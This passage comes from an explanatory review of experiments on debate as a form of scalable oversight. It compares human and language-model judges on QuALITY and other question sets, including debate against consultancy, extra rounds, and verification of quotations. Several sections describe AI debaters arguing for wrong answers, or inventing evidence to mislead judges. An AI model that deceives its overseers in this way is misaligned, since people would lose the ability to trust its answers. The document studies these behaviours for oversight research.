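Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater needs fewer quotations because a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent can't refute it. The exponential saving depends on the judge making the same inference to accept the branches of the tree that nobody disputed. The inference seems to have worked in this small experiment, where both debaters had read the story and wanted to win.

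The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Reading an eighth as much therefore lowered the judges' accuracy by roughly eight percentage points.

The advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 provided only 127 characters of new quotations per round of debate, compared with 362 for human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted had already been quoted. GPT-4 was also bad at lying, as judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

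### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the judge model picked the most persuasive one. A debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The median story was about 7,000 tokens, or perhaps 5,500 words, so the judge read at most about a sixth as much text as in the median story.

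The 21 human judges, who had passed a trial period, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Language models judged the same kind of debate.

| What the judge saw | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more (estimate) | 92.5% |

Debate brought people close to the accuracy expected from reading the story, although the 60% and 89% figures come from different sets of questions. For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between answering unaided and reading the whole story.

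Judges probably saved a smaller share of the time than of the reading. Across the whole project, including training and pilots, people spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of more than nine minutes each. At 250 words a minute, reading 900 words takes less than four minutes and reading the story takes about 22. The average is rough, because it mixes debates with consultancies and includes sessions in which the judge asked questions. But it suggests that judges saved roughly half the time rather than five-sixths, since they also had to think about what they read.

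Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. But six judges who each read up to 900 words together read as much as one person who reads the entire story. The judges can read at the same time, which may matter more than the total amount of reading when an answer is urgent.

In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often when the story contained a sentence that would have settled the matter. These debaters could read the whole text and still missed the flaw in the other side's case. Finding a false claim in a large argument tree would be harder.

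Khan and colleagues also found that the model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Any free text gave the dishonest debater a chance to mislead. The one-round study by Parrish and colleagues also found that quotations helped but arguments didn't. The MNIST judge saw no arguments. Much of the saving in these experiments seems to come from having two opponents select the evidence. People may differ from models here, but 81% of the human judges who gave feedback said they relied mostly on the quotations.

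A program has to verify the quotations. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect it.

### More rounds didn't help

Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds with model judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds, although longer debates should help the judge when a question needs a deep argument. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5 got significantly worse after the second round. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions between rounds. About 44% of those surveyed thought more than three rounds would be useful, but the researchers didn't report testing this with people.

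Training the debaters didn't change the pattern. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates. The paper also tests a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. On harder ones, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. Replies therefore added at most a few percentage points.

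In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) take the lack of improvement as a sign that debaters can settle QuALITY questions with their opening statements. If so, these questions hardly test debaters' ability to find flaws in each other's answers, the part of debate that matters most for large arguments.

These debates also can't show how a judge's work grows with the depth of a tree, since the judge reads the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues cut the judge's reading from about 5,500 words to 900, a factor of six. If 900 words were also enough for a book ten times as long, the factor would be 60, but they leave open how well debate would work with much more evidence. An experiment to measure growth with depth would have to use questions that need successively deeper arguments and record how much more the judge has to read to stay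 equally accurate.

A saving by a constant factor can still be large. In the earlier model of how much the judge reads, the judge had to read 2,480 words for a path of depth 12 and a 20,000-word source, or 22,480 words in total. If quotations amounting to 3.5% of the source were enough, the judge would read 700 words instead of the full source, and the total would fall to 3,180.

### When the judge can see everything

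Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Only three of the sets had a text hidden from the judge. The others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and each debate had three rounds with a limit of 150 words per turn. The judges were four language models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

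On the three reading tasks, every judge except Gemma was more accurate with a debate than with neither a debate nor the article. But all four judges were more accurate when they read the article than when they judged a debate. A language model can read a few thousand words quickly and with little compute, so debate saved no useful amount of effort in these tasks. The saving matters when the judge is a person or the text is too long for the model.

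On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The two judges in the middle are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no knowledge that it lacked. On the questions with images, debate and direct answering performed too similarly to tell which was better. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any type of task.

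*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also concludes from the evidence that debate does not clearly beat asking the judge directly when no information is hidden from the judge. Because that evidence comes largely from Google DeepMind itself, the paper is not independent confirmation.

Kenton and colleagues examined 12 of the debates about simple logic problems that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the wrong verdict came from the judge's own faulty reasoning. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge still chose the other side. Perhaps the judge would have done better if asked to rule only on that step, but the experiment didn't try this.

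Debate did beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is an easy baseline because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. People often use AI systems this way, but the model then usually gives its own best answer. When Kenton and colleagues counted only the cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the adviser was right on 88% of the reading questions, and judges did better on those questions with one adviser than with a debate. But they believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong, and were much more likely to notice a wrong answer in a debate.

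All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and results with newer models are inconclusive. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95% in the same setting (p = 0.068). The researchers ran more than 40 experiments with language models, so a few results this strong could occur by chance. In most settings, debate did not help model judges the way it helped people.

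Some judges may find a debate harder to use than a record of how two models reached agreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. When the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can check an agreed line of reasoning more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated opponents, but a strong judge learns from the conflict. A judge who relies on agreement has less protection when both models make the same mistake.
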